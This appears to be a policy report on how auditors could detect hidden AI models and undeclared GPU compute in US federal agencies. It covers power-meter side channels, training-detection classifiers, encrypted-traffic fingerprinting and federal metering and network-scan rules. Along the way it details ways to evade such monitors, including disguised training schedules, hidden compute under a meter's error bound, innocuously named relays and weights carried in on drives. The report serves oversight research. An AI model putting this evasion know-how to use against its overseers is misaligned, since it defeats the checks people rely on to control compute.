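Heim and colleagues cite research that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy from readings on more than 3,000 jobs. They note that results are likely to be worse in practice because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and a real data centre is much more varied. They also say that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

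A more basic problem is that two models can have the same design. Suppose an agency has declared a chatbot that uses a downloaded model with 70 billion weights, and an official secretly runs a retrained copy on the next server. Both models perform the same sequence of operations on different numbers. A chip's power draw depends slightly on those numbers, but probably far more on the kind of question and the number of users. Memory use is of limited help because serving software often reserves most of a GPU's memory at the start, whatever the size of the model.

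Counting a tool's output may work better than monitoring its chips. An official might declare 1,500 GPU-hours in a month for a summarising tool that needs only 740. An auditor could run a sample of documents through the tool and find that it summarises 1,000 per GPU-hour. If the tool's records list 740,000 summarised documents for that month, it needed about 740 GPU-hours, and the other 760 declared hours are unexplained.

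This calculation gives only a rough estimate. A server that receives many requests at once can process them together, so a summary takes less computing at a busy time than in the middle of the night. A tool used only as declared, but by few people, could need several times as many hours as the trial suggests. The auditor would have to run the trial under conditions similar to the tool's normal use, and would also need a document count that the official could not inflate.

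Auditors could also test whether the declared model did the declared work. Baker and colleagues propose saving inputs and outputs, then rerunning a random sample on a computer the auditor trusts. They believe that inference can be made exactly repeatable, so the declared model should produce the same outputs. This would expose an official who listed one model and ran another, as long as the saved records came from the hidden model. An official who kept two sets of records could hand over only the set from the declared model. The auditor would therefore also need to count the hours the chips worked and check that the saved work was enough to account for them.

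The most direct method is to inspect the files. An auditor with access to a server can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, for each file of model weights. Comparing these hashes with those of the declared models would distinguish a retrained copy from the original, even though their readings look alike. This would not detect a declared copy used for an undeclared purpose, or a file that the official had encrypted or removed before the visit.

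Most verification research avoids this approach because rival governments and companies will not let each other inspect their models. Heim and colleagues note that cloud services are normally designed so that providers cannot inspect their customers' code or data. Baker and colleagues hope that chips will one day sign certificates showing which model produced which answers, but doubt that current chips are secure enough. An auditor inside the same government may not need such elaborate methods. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring all inference is difficult, but point out that more access, including physical inspections, can often make up for missing technology. On an agency's own servers, permission to log in and inspect may help an auditor more than a better classifier would.

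### What federal agencies must record

Federal rules on data centres do not provide a government-wide register of GPUs and the hours they run that an auditor could use to apply these methods to a US agency. A 2014 law required 24 large agencies to report their data centres to OMB, mainly to close surplus ones and save money. For a time agencies also had to report how fully they used their servers.

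OMB relaxed this in June 2019, according to GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2021). Each agency could now define an underutilised server for itself and report how many it had, without giving actual utilisation. The agencies' definitions varied widely, and GAO asked OMB to revise the measure. GAO found that by September 2022, 14 agencies reported meeting the targets for metering and utilisation. Because the agencies had written their own definitions, those reports give little idea of how busy their servers were.

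OMB also narrowed its definition of a data centre in 2019, and agencies dropped about 4,500 facilities from their inventories. GAO objected because an unsecured facility could give attackers a way in. The change also made it harder for an auditor to find undeclared AI, because OMB no longer received a list of those facilities, any of which might have had room for a server.

Congress let the old provisions expire. In 2023 it passed a new law that moved the focus from efficiency to cybersecurity, resilience and availability, according to the federal Chief Information Officers Council's page *Federal Data Center Enhancement Act*. Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, told agencies in *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* to use automated monitoring tools, including tools that track electricity use, in all new data centres, and in existing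 ones where this was cost-effective.

A data centre also counted as new if the agency substantially upgraded its computing equipment. Installing case D's 1,000 GPUs after January 2025 would probably have qualified, while adding case A's single server probably would not. The guidance generally did not apply to commercial cloud data centres, which leaves out case B. Agencies were not asked to report how many GPUs they had or how many hours the chips ran, but they had to report whether they complied, and the Council published their answers.

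GAO then asked for evidence. Of the 24 agencies, 21 had data centres, and GAO's *Federal Data Centers*, published in November 2026, found that none of the 21 had fully met all five of OMB's requirements. Ten had fully met the requirement for automated monitoring, nine had partly met it and two had not met it. Nine agencies said they used automated tools, but the documents they gave GAO did not always support this. Only 10 agencies had fully met the requirement to make key decisions about data centres at agency level, where the chief information officer should be involved. At the other 11, a large purchase of servers may be easier to make without that officer's knowledge.

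Both the law and the guidance have expired, and GAO has recommended that Congress renew the law or replace it with one that reflects the growth of AI. A replacement could require each agency to register its GPUs by serial number and record how many hours each server is busy each month. Agencies with working monitoring tools could probably do this cheaply. An auditor would then have figures for capacity and idle time, but the agency's own administrators would run the tools that produced them.

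## What electricity use reveals

An administrator may be able to falsify a server's readings about itself, but not the electricity it uses. Every calculation takes energy, and an auditor can fit an off-chip meter to the cable that supplies it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that the operator has to change what the chip does to change the current in that cable. But the auditor needs physical access to fit the meter and must then protect it from tampering.

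In practice, the electricity recorded by such a meter is a poor measure of how much computing took place, though it can be a good guide to what kind of computing it was. An auditor therefore can't rely on it as an independent check on an agency's logs. If the agency declares 3,000 GPU-hours and the electricity points to 3,760, the difference is weak evidence that 760 GPU-hours went undeclared.

### Why energy does not fix the amount of computing

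Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a machine's power use with a short equation:

*P = rF + P₀*

*P*, the only quantity the meter measures, is the power the machine draws, in watts (joules per second). *F* is the number of operations it performs each second, and *r* is the energy each operation uses, in joules. *P₀* is the power used for everything else, such as cooling, moving data in and out, and keeping an idle chip switched on.

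If *r* and *P₀* were constant, an auditor could measure them once and calculate *F* from any later reading. To measure how much *r* varies, the researchers ran the same type of calculation in 60 different ways on an A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU from 2020. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a difference of about 25 times.

Most of that difference came from the number format. Chips can store numbers in more or fewer bits, and arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy. Changing the format alone changed energy use by a factor of 13.5. Changing the values of the numbers changed it by a factor of almost two, because a circuit uses energy when its bits switch, and multiplying zeros switches very few. The researchers could not set the chip's clock speed on the machine they used, but they estimate that the effect of clock speed on voltage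 could change energy use by another factor of about 1.5.

The overhead *P₀* varied too. The card drew as little as 63 watts when cold and idle, and as much as 96 watts just after heavy work.

The same meter reading can come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little. Measuring for longer averages out random errors in the meter, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about how much energy each operation uses.

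### The largest computation a meter can miss

Kimpson and colleagues express this uncertainty as a number, β. It is the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, divided by the amount of declared work the machine could have done at full speed over the same period. If β is 0.1, the operator could have hidden work equal to up to a tenth of the machine's capacity. The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran.

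It starts with the most energy that the declared work could honestly have used, with every operation at its most expensive and the overhead at its highest. The auditor has no reason for suspicion unless the meter shows more than that. But the declared work may actually have been cheap and the overhead low, in which case the difference could have powered something else. Dividing that difference by the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation gives the largest hidden job that the energy allows:

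*β (energy limit) = (h × spread in cost + spread in overhead ÷ top speed) ÷ lowest hidden cost*

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The spread in energy per declared operation is the highest value minus the lowest, and the spread in overhead is the same difference for *P₀*.

Hidden work also has to fit into the machine's spare time, which sets a second limit. More declared work makes the energy used by hidden work easier to conceal but leaves less time for it, so as *h* rises, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls. β is the smaller of the two limits, so its worst case is where they are equal.

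On the A100, the limits on hidden work set by power and by spare capacity meet when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. The chip's top speed in the declared format is 312 trillion operations a second, so the declared work amounts to 131 trillion. If the auditor has confirmed the number format, each operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and the declared work draws between 144 and 287 watts. That range leaves 143 watts in doubt, and overhead, including an allowance for meter error, adds another 41, for a total of 184. At 0.51 picojoules per hidden operation, 184 watts could power about 361 trillion operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity (β = 1.16). β can exceed 1 because the chip performs arithmetic on shorter numbers up to twice as fast.

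In the worst case, a meter reading cannot rule out a hidden job bigger than anything the machine could have declared. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the operator at once. The 0.51 figure also comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. To see what was achievable in practice, Kimpson and colleagues tested a schedule that used no more energy than a run with no hidden work. It hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

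An auditor who knows more can reduce the uncertainty. The table adds one condition at a time and expresses each result as a number of GPUs in case D's 1,000-GPU cluster.

| What the auditor knows or assumes, besides the meter reading | β | Equivalent in case D |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1,160 GPUs |
| Also what the declared work costs, from rerunning it under known conditions | 0.34 | 340 GPUs |
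| Also that hidden operations cost at least as much as those of a language model the researchers measured | 0.071 | 71 GPUs |
| Also that the chip was warm and working throughout | 0.059 | 59 GPUs |

Fifty-nine GPUs could supply about 42,500 GPU-hours in thirty days, slightly more than the 36,000 GPU-hours unexplained in case D's accounts. Even under the strictest conditions, then, a power meter would be about as precise as reasonably good bookkeeping, though it would not rely on the scheduler's log.

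The conversion is only a rough guide. The researchers measured A100s one at a time, using each chip's own energy counter, and have no version of the formula for many chips sharing power and cooling. An outside meter would also measure losses in the power supply, which would make β larger.

The conditions are also hard to meet. Rerunning the declared work helps little unless the auditor knows the clock speed of the original run. Without it, β stays at about 1, and the researchers say no method of observing the clock from outside is ready for use. An auditor within the government could order an agency to fix its clock speeds, but would have to rely on the agency's own administrators to carry out the order. The third condition concerns the hidden work, which the auditor can't inspect.

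A meter is more useful for a machine that is supposed to be idle. With no declared work, *h* is zero and only the uncertainty about overhead remains. The same formula then gives a β of 0.26, or about 0.05 if hidden operations use as much energy as those of the measured language model. If the official in case A has described the server as a spare, a meter on its cable would quickly show that it is in use.

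### Telling what kind of work ran

Gargiulo and Kulp studied the pattern of a GPU's current instead of its total energy use. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a recent data-centre GPU, and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered training and running 17 language models, as well as 25 other workloads, including idling. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data.

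Training was recognisable mainly by a brief, distinctive drop in current when the software updates the model's weights. The current drops because this step involves more data movement than arithmetic. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but the classifier worked nearly as well with one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised the detection rate for the fourth disguise to at least 98%.

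The disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. A job that normally takes 100,000 GPU-hours would take between 139,000 and 326,000.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor that, unlike a classifier of this kind, doesn't need examples of the work it is supposed to catch. It uses a statistical model of an H200 GPU's current, recorded while the GPU was idle or doing declared inference, and raises an alarm when later readings don't fit the model. In the main test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within 3 seconds, although in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began.

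This approach suits the inventory rules better than a training detector does, because agencies must declare inference as well as training. The check raises an alarm when a chip does any work unlike what was declared for it. When Kimpson left one declared kind of inference out of the reference recordings, the check flagged all of it. It might therefore flag an undeclared model whose work looks different enough from the declared work. He did not test whether it could detect one model's inference hidden in another's.

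The check depends heavily on the reference recordings. If they leave out some of the declared work, the monitor can raise false alarms. When idle time was missing, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, so an auditor would soon notice the mistake. If the operator runs training while the auditor is making the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training and raise no alarm on declared work, so nothing alerts the auditor to the problem. An auditor therefore has to supervise the recordings and then test the monitor with work that should trigger it. The test is not conclusive, because a monitor can pass an easy one and still miss training that more closely resembles the declared work.

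The reference recordings also need to cover several days. In a small trial, references recorded in a few minutes on one day led to 29% of the same declared inference being flagged on other days.

False alarms would be a problem in a large cluster. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work, and at that rate 1,000 GPUs with a probe each would produce about 114 an hour. This is only an extrapolation from a single chip that was idle for most of those hours, but it suggests that an auditor would have to look for alarms that occur on many GPUs at the same time. A large training job would probably cause such simultaneous alarms, since its chips work in step.

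### One meter for a whole facility

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single meter on a building's power supply can detect AI training, which would avoid the expense of fitting a probe to every GPU. When many GPUs train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, usually about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. Inference for many users has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. The researchers wrote a program that looks for the rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down.

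The researchers had no recordings from a real data centre, so they tested the program on simulated ones. They based the training simulation on published measurements, but they devised the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. When the operator did not try to hide training, the program detected it in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

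A simple meter is sufficient, but it needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. By combining evidence over a whole day, however, the program caught 87% of the disguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. It had caught 44% after an hour and 75% after six. Longer monitoring would have caught almost none of the rest. When the researchers tried this disguise on a small language model, training needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

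A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make far more of an auditor's flags correct. In the earlier example, officials had hidden 10 of 1,000 unlisted runs, and only 15% of the flags were correct. If all 10 were disguised training runs, each behind its own meter, this program would flag about 9 of them and one innocent run, so about 90% of its flags would be correct.

The real figure would probably be lower, because the program detects a rhythm that isn't unique to training. A server that processes documents in regular batches can produce a similar rhythm, and so can a chip's power controls. If 20 of the 990 non-training runs had such a rhythm, the share of correct flags would fall to about 29%.

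The program could also miss training that makes up only a small part of a facility's load. The researchers tested shares only down to 20%, and training a model on 59 of case D's 1,000 GPUs would use about 6% of the cluster.

### Why the two questions get such different answers

To find out how much computing ran, an auditor has to convert energy into operations, and the conversion rate depends on the operator's choices, which the meter does not show. To find out what ran, the auditor looks for patterns over time that the task itself creates. Training has to update the weights, and chips that train a model together have to wait for one another. An operator can blur these patterns, but in the experiments doing so made training slower or less effective. More observation also makes a pattern easier to identify, but it does not help determine how much energy each operation uses.

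The published figures exaggerate the contrast, however. A β of 1.16 is an upper limit that allows for anything the chip could conceivably do, while the detection rates of 97% and 87% apply only to the workloads and disguises that the researchers tried. Someone may invent a better disguise. It is fairer to compare those rates with the schedule they tested, which hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity and is still a poor result for the auditor.

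The two kinds of evidence can support each other, because a disguised job uses more computing, which makes it harder to fit into the accounts. Suppose the team in case D wants to hide a second training job of 100,000 GPU-hours in its monthly remainder of 36,000. The job would take nearly three months, or more than five with the disguise that needs 93% more computing.

A training rhythm on the facility meter does not show whose job produced it or how large the job was.

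### One server in a large hall

Case A involves no training, so the only electrical evidence is how much power the server uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 1 kilowatt for each modern data-centre GPU, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Eight GPUs would therefore draw about 8 kilowatts when busy, or roughly 10 including cooling.

A server that draws 10 kilowatts accounts for 0.1% of the load in a 10-megawatt data hall. If the hall's consumption rises by 2% on a hot afternoon, the increase equals the draw of 20 such servers. An auditor would have little chance of noticing case A from the hall's meter.

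The position of the meter therefore matters more than its accuracy. The same server would account for about 1% of the load in a 1-megawatt hall and about 10% in a 100-kilowatt server room. On a single rack that draws 20 kilowatts, the server's 8 kilowatts would be 40% of the total. A meter on the server's own cable would measure only the server. Case A is thus easiest to find in a small office's server room, which may also be where auditors are least likely to look.

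Past readings can also help. If the load on a rack rises by 8 kilowatts one Tuesday and stays there, the auditor can ask what someone installed that day. There will usually be an innocent explanation. Even when there isn't, the reading shows only that a machine is busy, not which model it is running.

In cases B and C, the agency's electricity meters don't measure the chips' power use, because the chips are in someone else's building, where they also serve many other customers.

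### Facilities on no register

An official might also keep the chips in a building that isn't on any register. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how large a hidden facility has to be before outsiders can find it. They were writing about international agreements, so they considered satellite and aerial images as well as electricity records.

They found that detection is fairly good at about 10,000 GPUs, where a facility draws around 10 megawatts. Such a facility needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building that may be quite small. They cite a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

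A facility with 1,000 GPUs drawing 1 megawatt is unlikely to be detected, because it can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A facility with 100 GPUs drawing 100 kilowatts fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning and has almost no distinctive visible features.

| Size | Continuous load | What it can be mistaken for | Chance of detection from outside |
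|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs | 10 MW | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, large campuses | Good, mainly from satellite images |
| 1,000 GPUs | 1 MW | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores | Poor |
| 100 GPUs | 100 kW | Ordinary mid-size businesses | Almost none |

A data centre tends to draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less when they are empty. But cold stores and telephone exchanges also run all night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. A 100-kilowatt load would not stand out at millions of other American businesses. Searching through them would also require electricity companies to cooperate.

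These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs could escape notice if someone were hiding them.

Case D's 1,000 GPUs would be hard to find in a search of this kind. But an agency's auditor has an easier task than a foreign inspector, because the auditor can start with the agency's own electricity bills and compare each building's consumption with its past use. Suppose an office building normally draws 150 kilowatts. Case D would add about 1,000 kilowatts, raising the bill more than sevenfold. A hundred GPUs would raise it by about two-thirds, which should still attract attention. Case A's server would add about 7%, as could a warm summer.

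This comparison works only if the agency receives a bill based on actual use. In many leased buildings the landlord pays for electricity and recovers the cost through the rent. The auditor would then need the landlord's records, or another way to learn whether the building contains servers.

A hidden model that serves office staff may also lack the steady load that reveals a data centre, because staff would use it mostly during working hours, when the rest of the building is busy too. The server would still draw some power at night, so it would be easiest to detect in readings from nights and weekends.

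### What federal meters record

US law requires federal agencies to meter their buildings to help save energy. Under the Department of Energy's *Federal Metering Guidance* (2022), agencies must, as far as practicable, use "advanced" meters, which record consumption at least hourly and transmit the readings at least daily. Where an advanced meter is not practicable, the agency may install a standard meter, which only keeps a running total. A July 2025 Department of Energy list of energy requirements still included the metering requirement.

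The rule applies to data centres of at least 1,000 square feet (about 93 square metres) and to ordinary office buildings of at least 25,000 square feet. An agency can exclude a building that it plans to sell or demolish within five years, or one where it does not pay for electricity according to use. The second exclusion covers the leased buildings where an auditor would have no electricity bill to examine.

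The guidance applies to whole structures, not to rooms or racks. If case A's server is in an office building, a single meter for the building satisfies the guidance. Agencies may add submeters, which measure part of a building's consumption, but they don't have to.

OMB's requirements were once stricter. A 2019 memorandum told agencies to install advanced meters and submeters in every data centre above 100 kilowatts that they planned to keep open. The submeters had to allow an estimate of how much electricity went to the computers and how much to cooling and other overheads. An auditor would then have had a separate figure for case D's computers, but not for a single server in a hall. According to a footnote in Martorana's later guidance, the memorandum expired on 30 September 2022, though the Department of Energy still described it as current policy that October.

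That later guidance did not specify how often its monitoring tools should take readings or whether they should cover each rack. OMB's public *FDCEA Compliance Report*, a table of agencies' own answers from July 2025, has no column on power monitoring, though it has columns on decision-making, uptime and physical security.

Some of the answers suggest an auditor would first have to locate the meters. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported that no single office managed its more than 258 data centres. The Department of Homeland Security said its components had bought some commercial data centre space outside the central purchasing programme, and that it planned to get better information about those sites.

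In June 2026, about three months before the law and the guidance expired, Gizmodo, citing WIRED, reported that there was no clear plan to renew or replace the law. The building-metering duty remains, so a federal data centre must now generally have at least one meter per building with hourly readings, and less where an exclusion applies.

A bill in the House of Representatives would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to improve how data centres measure and report their energy use. The summary in the House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9372, Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act* mentions standard metrics, best practices and ways to share data, but not new meters for federal agencies.

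Hourly readings are far too infrequent for any of the methods that identify training. The facility detector needs at least 7,200 readings an hour, and an hourly meter averages over thousands of training cycles. Hourly readings can show a large new load, or a building that uses more electricity at night than its declared equipment explains. They might reveal case D in an office building, but are unlikely to reveal case A in a data hall.

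Faster meters would produce a manageable amount of data. Two readings a second from each of case D's 125 servers would come to 21.6 million readings a day. At four bytes each, that is about 86 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of the 140-gigabyte model. The main expenses would be buying the meters, fitting them to the right cables and paying someone to investigate the alarms.

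## What network traffic reveals

In cases B and C the agency's electricity meters don't measure the chips' power use, but prompts still have to reach the chips, and in case B they normally cross a network the agency runs. Three kinds of traffic could reveal a hidden model: transfers of its weights, prompts and answers passing between the model and its users, and calls to an outside vendor's service.

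### How much data a model moves

Weights are by far the largest. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second would take about 2.2 hours, using the connection's full capacity. The 140-gigabyte model would take about 19 minutes.

Exchanging text with a model takes far less data than transferring the model itself. A token averages four to four and a half characters of English, and each character takes one byte, so an office that exchanges ten million tokens a day with a model moves only 40 to 45 megabytes of text. Many services send each token of an answer in its own message, with labels and addresses attached. Assuming these add 200 bytes per token, the daily total could reach about 2 gigabytes, or about a seventieth of the 140-gigabyte model.

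| Traffic | Size | Where it travels |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, one trillion at one byte each | 1,000 GB, once | Into the agency, or out if someone takes a copy |
| Weights, 70 billion at two bytes each | 140 GB, once | The same |
| Prompts and answers on the agency's own server, ten million tokens a day | 40–45 MB a day, plus wrapping | Inside the agency |
| The same work sent to a vendor | 40–45 MB a day, plus wrapping | Out to the vendor and back |

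Even heavy use can be hard to see in network traffic. The 760 unexplained GPU-hours on the eight-GPU server could be enough to process about two billion tokens, or some 9 gigabytes of text. In 2025, a whistleblower reported a spike of similar size, 10 gigabytes, in outbound traffic at the National Labor Relations Board, but the server's traffic would be spread over a month, at about 300 megabytes a day.

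Moving a model is much easier to spot, though not as easy as its size suggests. An official could copy the 140-gigabyte model over thirty days at only 0.43 megabits a second, less than most video calls use. An auditor could still find the transfer by adding up a month's traffic for each outside address, but would miss it by looking only for sudden peaks. A model with 8 billion weights may take up only 8 gigabytes, about as much as a large software update.

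Security staff mostly watch outbound traffic because they worry about theft, but the official in case A downloads published weights, so the large flow is inbound. In case B, the weights can go straight from the publisher's site to the rented machine without crossing the agency's network.

### Names and addresses

Encryption hides what a message contains, but the network still needs to know where to deliver it. Before connecting, a computer usually looks up the numerical address that belongs to a name such as a vendor's website. An auditor can compare addresses and lookups with a list of known AI services. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, compiled a list with 184 entries for their program Agent Detector, which searches Windows computers for unapproved AI agents. (An agent is software in which a model decides what to do and other programs carry it out.)

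Several kinds of service make a list of AI vendors' web addresses less useful. Cloud platforms offer vendors' models under a web address that belongs to the customer. Aggregators resell hundreds of models through one address, so the traffic doesn't show which model someone used. A relay, which forwards requests to a vendor, can use any address its operator chooses, so an official could give it an unrelated name such as "printer-updates". Officials can often switch between these routes by changing a single setting.

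Some AI vendors also receive their traffic through content-delivery networks, companies that handle connections for many unrelated customers at shared addresses, so the address alone doesn't identify the vendor. Agent Detector gets the domain name from the computer's temporary record of recent lookups, but Canale and Soulis found that this record lasted only one to five minutes. An agent that connected intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. An agency that logged its lookups centrally could keep the names for months, provided its computers did not encrypt the lookups and send them elsewhere.

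The two researchers also tested whether a program's behaviour could replace the list. They ran 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads five times each on one workstation. Some of the ordinary workloads were twins of the agents, which did the same things but connected to a service with no AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. Agent Detector, which also checks which service a program connects to, flagged no twins and detected each agent in most of that agent's runs. The researchers acknowledge that the test is too small to give a reliable error rate, but the results for the twins show why an auditor needs to identify the service.

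### The size and timing of encrypted packets

If an address reveals too little, the traffic may reveal more. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, explains that the usual encryption for web traffic adds only a small constant to a message's length. When a chatbot sends its answer token by token, a ten-letter token therefore produces a message seven bytes longer than a three-letter one. Anyone who can watch the connection sees the sequence of message sizes and arrival times.

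The researchers tested whether that sequence reveals the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version to 28 commercial models 100 times. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted answers and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They then tested the classifiers on versions of the question held back from training, to see whether the classifiers had learned the topic and not just the wording.

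Each classifier's score combines the share of target conversations it catches with the share of its flags that are right. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were much lower for others, including two Amazon models that scored 71% and 78%.

Real traffic contains few conversations on any one topic, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected results for traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every target. For the same number of models, 17, they projected that a classifier set to catch a fifth of the targets would raise no false alarms. They advise caution about this projection, and the test was too small to confirm it. A classifier that catches one target in five would process 50,000 other conversations for each catch. Even if it had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions in the test, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1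 in 4,000. At that rate, it would raise about 12 false alarms for each catch, and only 7% of its flags would be right.

After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random padding to each message. In a test on one model, this lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending several tokens together also helps, and some vendors already do so, probably for other reasons. These changes protect users' privacy, but auditors who rely on the same traffic patterns lose some evidence.

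*Whisper Leak* analyses traffic that the observer already knows is going to an AI model, so its method can't find a hidden one. The method would probably also fail to detect an undeclared use of a declared tool, such as an official sorting employees with a model declared for sorting public comments. A program that sorts files can receive each answer as one short message instead of word by word, which leaves no sequence to analyse.

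Encrypted traffic can also reveal which model is in use, which is closer to what an auditor needs. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts to each of ten open models, repeated each prompt 100 times, and recorded the 60,000 encrypted exchanges. Using only the size, direction and timing of the encrypted data, their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent, such as a request for a summary or for code, 77% of the time.

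Two of the ten models, Qwen3-14B-Base and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B, appear to be an original and a retrained copy, which would be hard to distinguish using power readings. The classifier's 97.7% score is an average over the ten models, so even if every error had involved these two, it would have recognised them about 88% of the time. Network traffic probably distinguishes them because a retrained model writes different answers, and the length and rhythm of those answers show in the traffic. Two polished chatbots of the same design might be harder to separate.

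The test conditions, however, made identification easier. Pouryousef and colleagues ran small models on their own server, compared them on the same prompts and gave the classifier examples of all ten models in the test. Such a classifier would label any other model as one of those ten, so it could not identify an undeclared model for which an auditor had no examples. The timing also depends partly on the server and its software, so moving a model to a different machine could change its pattern.

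An auditor would first have to distinguish AI traffic from everything else on the network. *MINT* (2026) found that the bursts in generative-AI traffic come from the application, not the Wi-Fi or mobile network that carries it, so a pattern learned on one network might hold on another. *ANT* (2026) provides traffic recordings for auditing agents without reading their messages, because earlier collections lacked the cycle in which an agent consults a model, uses a tool and processes the result. But the false-alarm rate would have to be extremely low. If an agency's computers make ten million connections a day, a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

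### What never leaves the building

In case A, if the users work in the same building as the server, none of this traffic reaches the agency's outer boundary, so egress records would not show it even if a thousand people used the model every day. Records from the switches inside the building could show that many desktops had begun to connect to one machine, but file servers and internal websites produce much the same pattern. The official could also put the model on a server that staff already use for something else, which would make the change harder to notice.

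The download is the other chance to detect the model, but the official can avoid it by bringing in the weights on a drive. A fast portable drive can transfer 1 gigabyte a second, so copying the 140-gigabyte model takes less than two and a half minutes. Copying the trillion-weight model takes about 17 minutes, compared with 2.2 hours over the network connection.

Many classified networks have no connection to the internet, so everything arrives by controlled transfer or on physical media, and no prompts or answers leave. An auditor would need records kept inside the network and permission to read them.

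In case C, the agency's network may carry only the files it exchanges with its contractor. The contractor calls the vendor from its own network, so the vendor's usage logs are a better place to look for those calls.

### Sensors between the chips

In case D, most of the traffic runs between the GPUs. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that a trusted computer can check it against the declared work. A tap reveals more than a power meter because it captures the numbers the chips exchange, not just how much power they use. Those numbers depend on the model's weights, so an auditor could in principle rerun the declared model, compare the results and detect the use of a retrained copy.

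Nobody has yet shown that such data can confirm that a cluster ran only the work its operator claimed, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Engineers also have to build suitable taps or find existing ones. Some versions could be added to today's machines, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Taps would add little in case A because the eight GPUs exchange data inside one server, and a small model may fit on a single GPU and hardly use the links between them.

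Limiting the traffic would take fewer resources than reading it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. At 2.6 million tokens an hour per GPU, such a group would handle about 330 million tokens an hour, or 1.5 gigabytes of text. That is only 3.3 megabits a second, so a limit of 10 megabits a second would leave ample room for inference.

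Training across several groups would be far too slow at that speed, because the groups have to exchange adjustments to the weights about once a second, and a single exchange for the 140-gigabyte model would take 31 hours. Newer training methods exchange data less often, which makes the limit less effective, and a group of 128 GPUs could still train a smaller model on its own. The limit also would not prevent hidden inference, since it is designed to allow inference.

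### What federal scans look for

US civilian agencies already search their networks for security reasons. *BOD 23-01*, a binding directive that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in October 2022, requires them to run an automated search for connected devices every seven days and begin a scan for security weaknesses every 14 days. Agencies must also be able to start a search for particular devices within 72 hours of a request from CISA.

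If the server in case A has an address on the agency's network, the weekly search should find it, but would list only the machine, not the model running on it. The second scan also records the operating system, applications and open ports (numbered entry points for connections), preferably using an account with enough access to look inside the machine. It might list a program commonly used to serve language models. Someone would then have to recognise the program's name and compare it with the AI inventory, but the directive doesn't require anyone to do this.

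The directive's exclusions matter more for AI than for most software. It leaves out short-lived assets such as containers, which are self-contained software packages and a common way to run a model, so it may not cover a model's container even though it covers the server underneath. It covers rented cloud machines only if they last, so the weekly searches could miss GPU machines that an official in case B rents on Monday and deletes on Wednesday. It also excludes services that a third party manages, such as the vendor's model in case C. CISA (2022) told agencies that physically isolated systems are out of scope too and that the directive doesn't deal with software management.

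In June, CISA (2026) announced a newer directive that requires agencies to tag devices exposed to the internet and confirm the list of exposed addresses every quarter. The directive is meant to speed up security repairs, and an agency has no reason to expose a hidden model for internal use to the internet.

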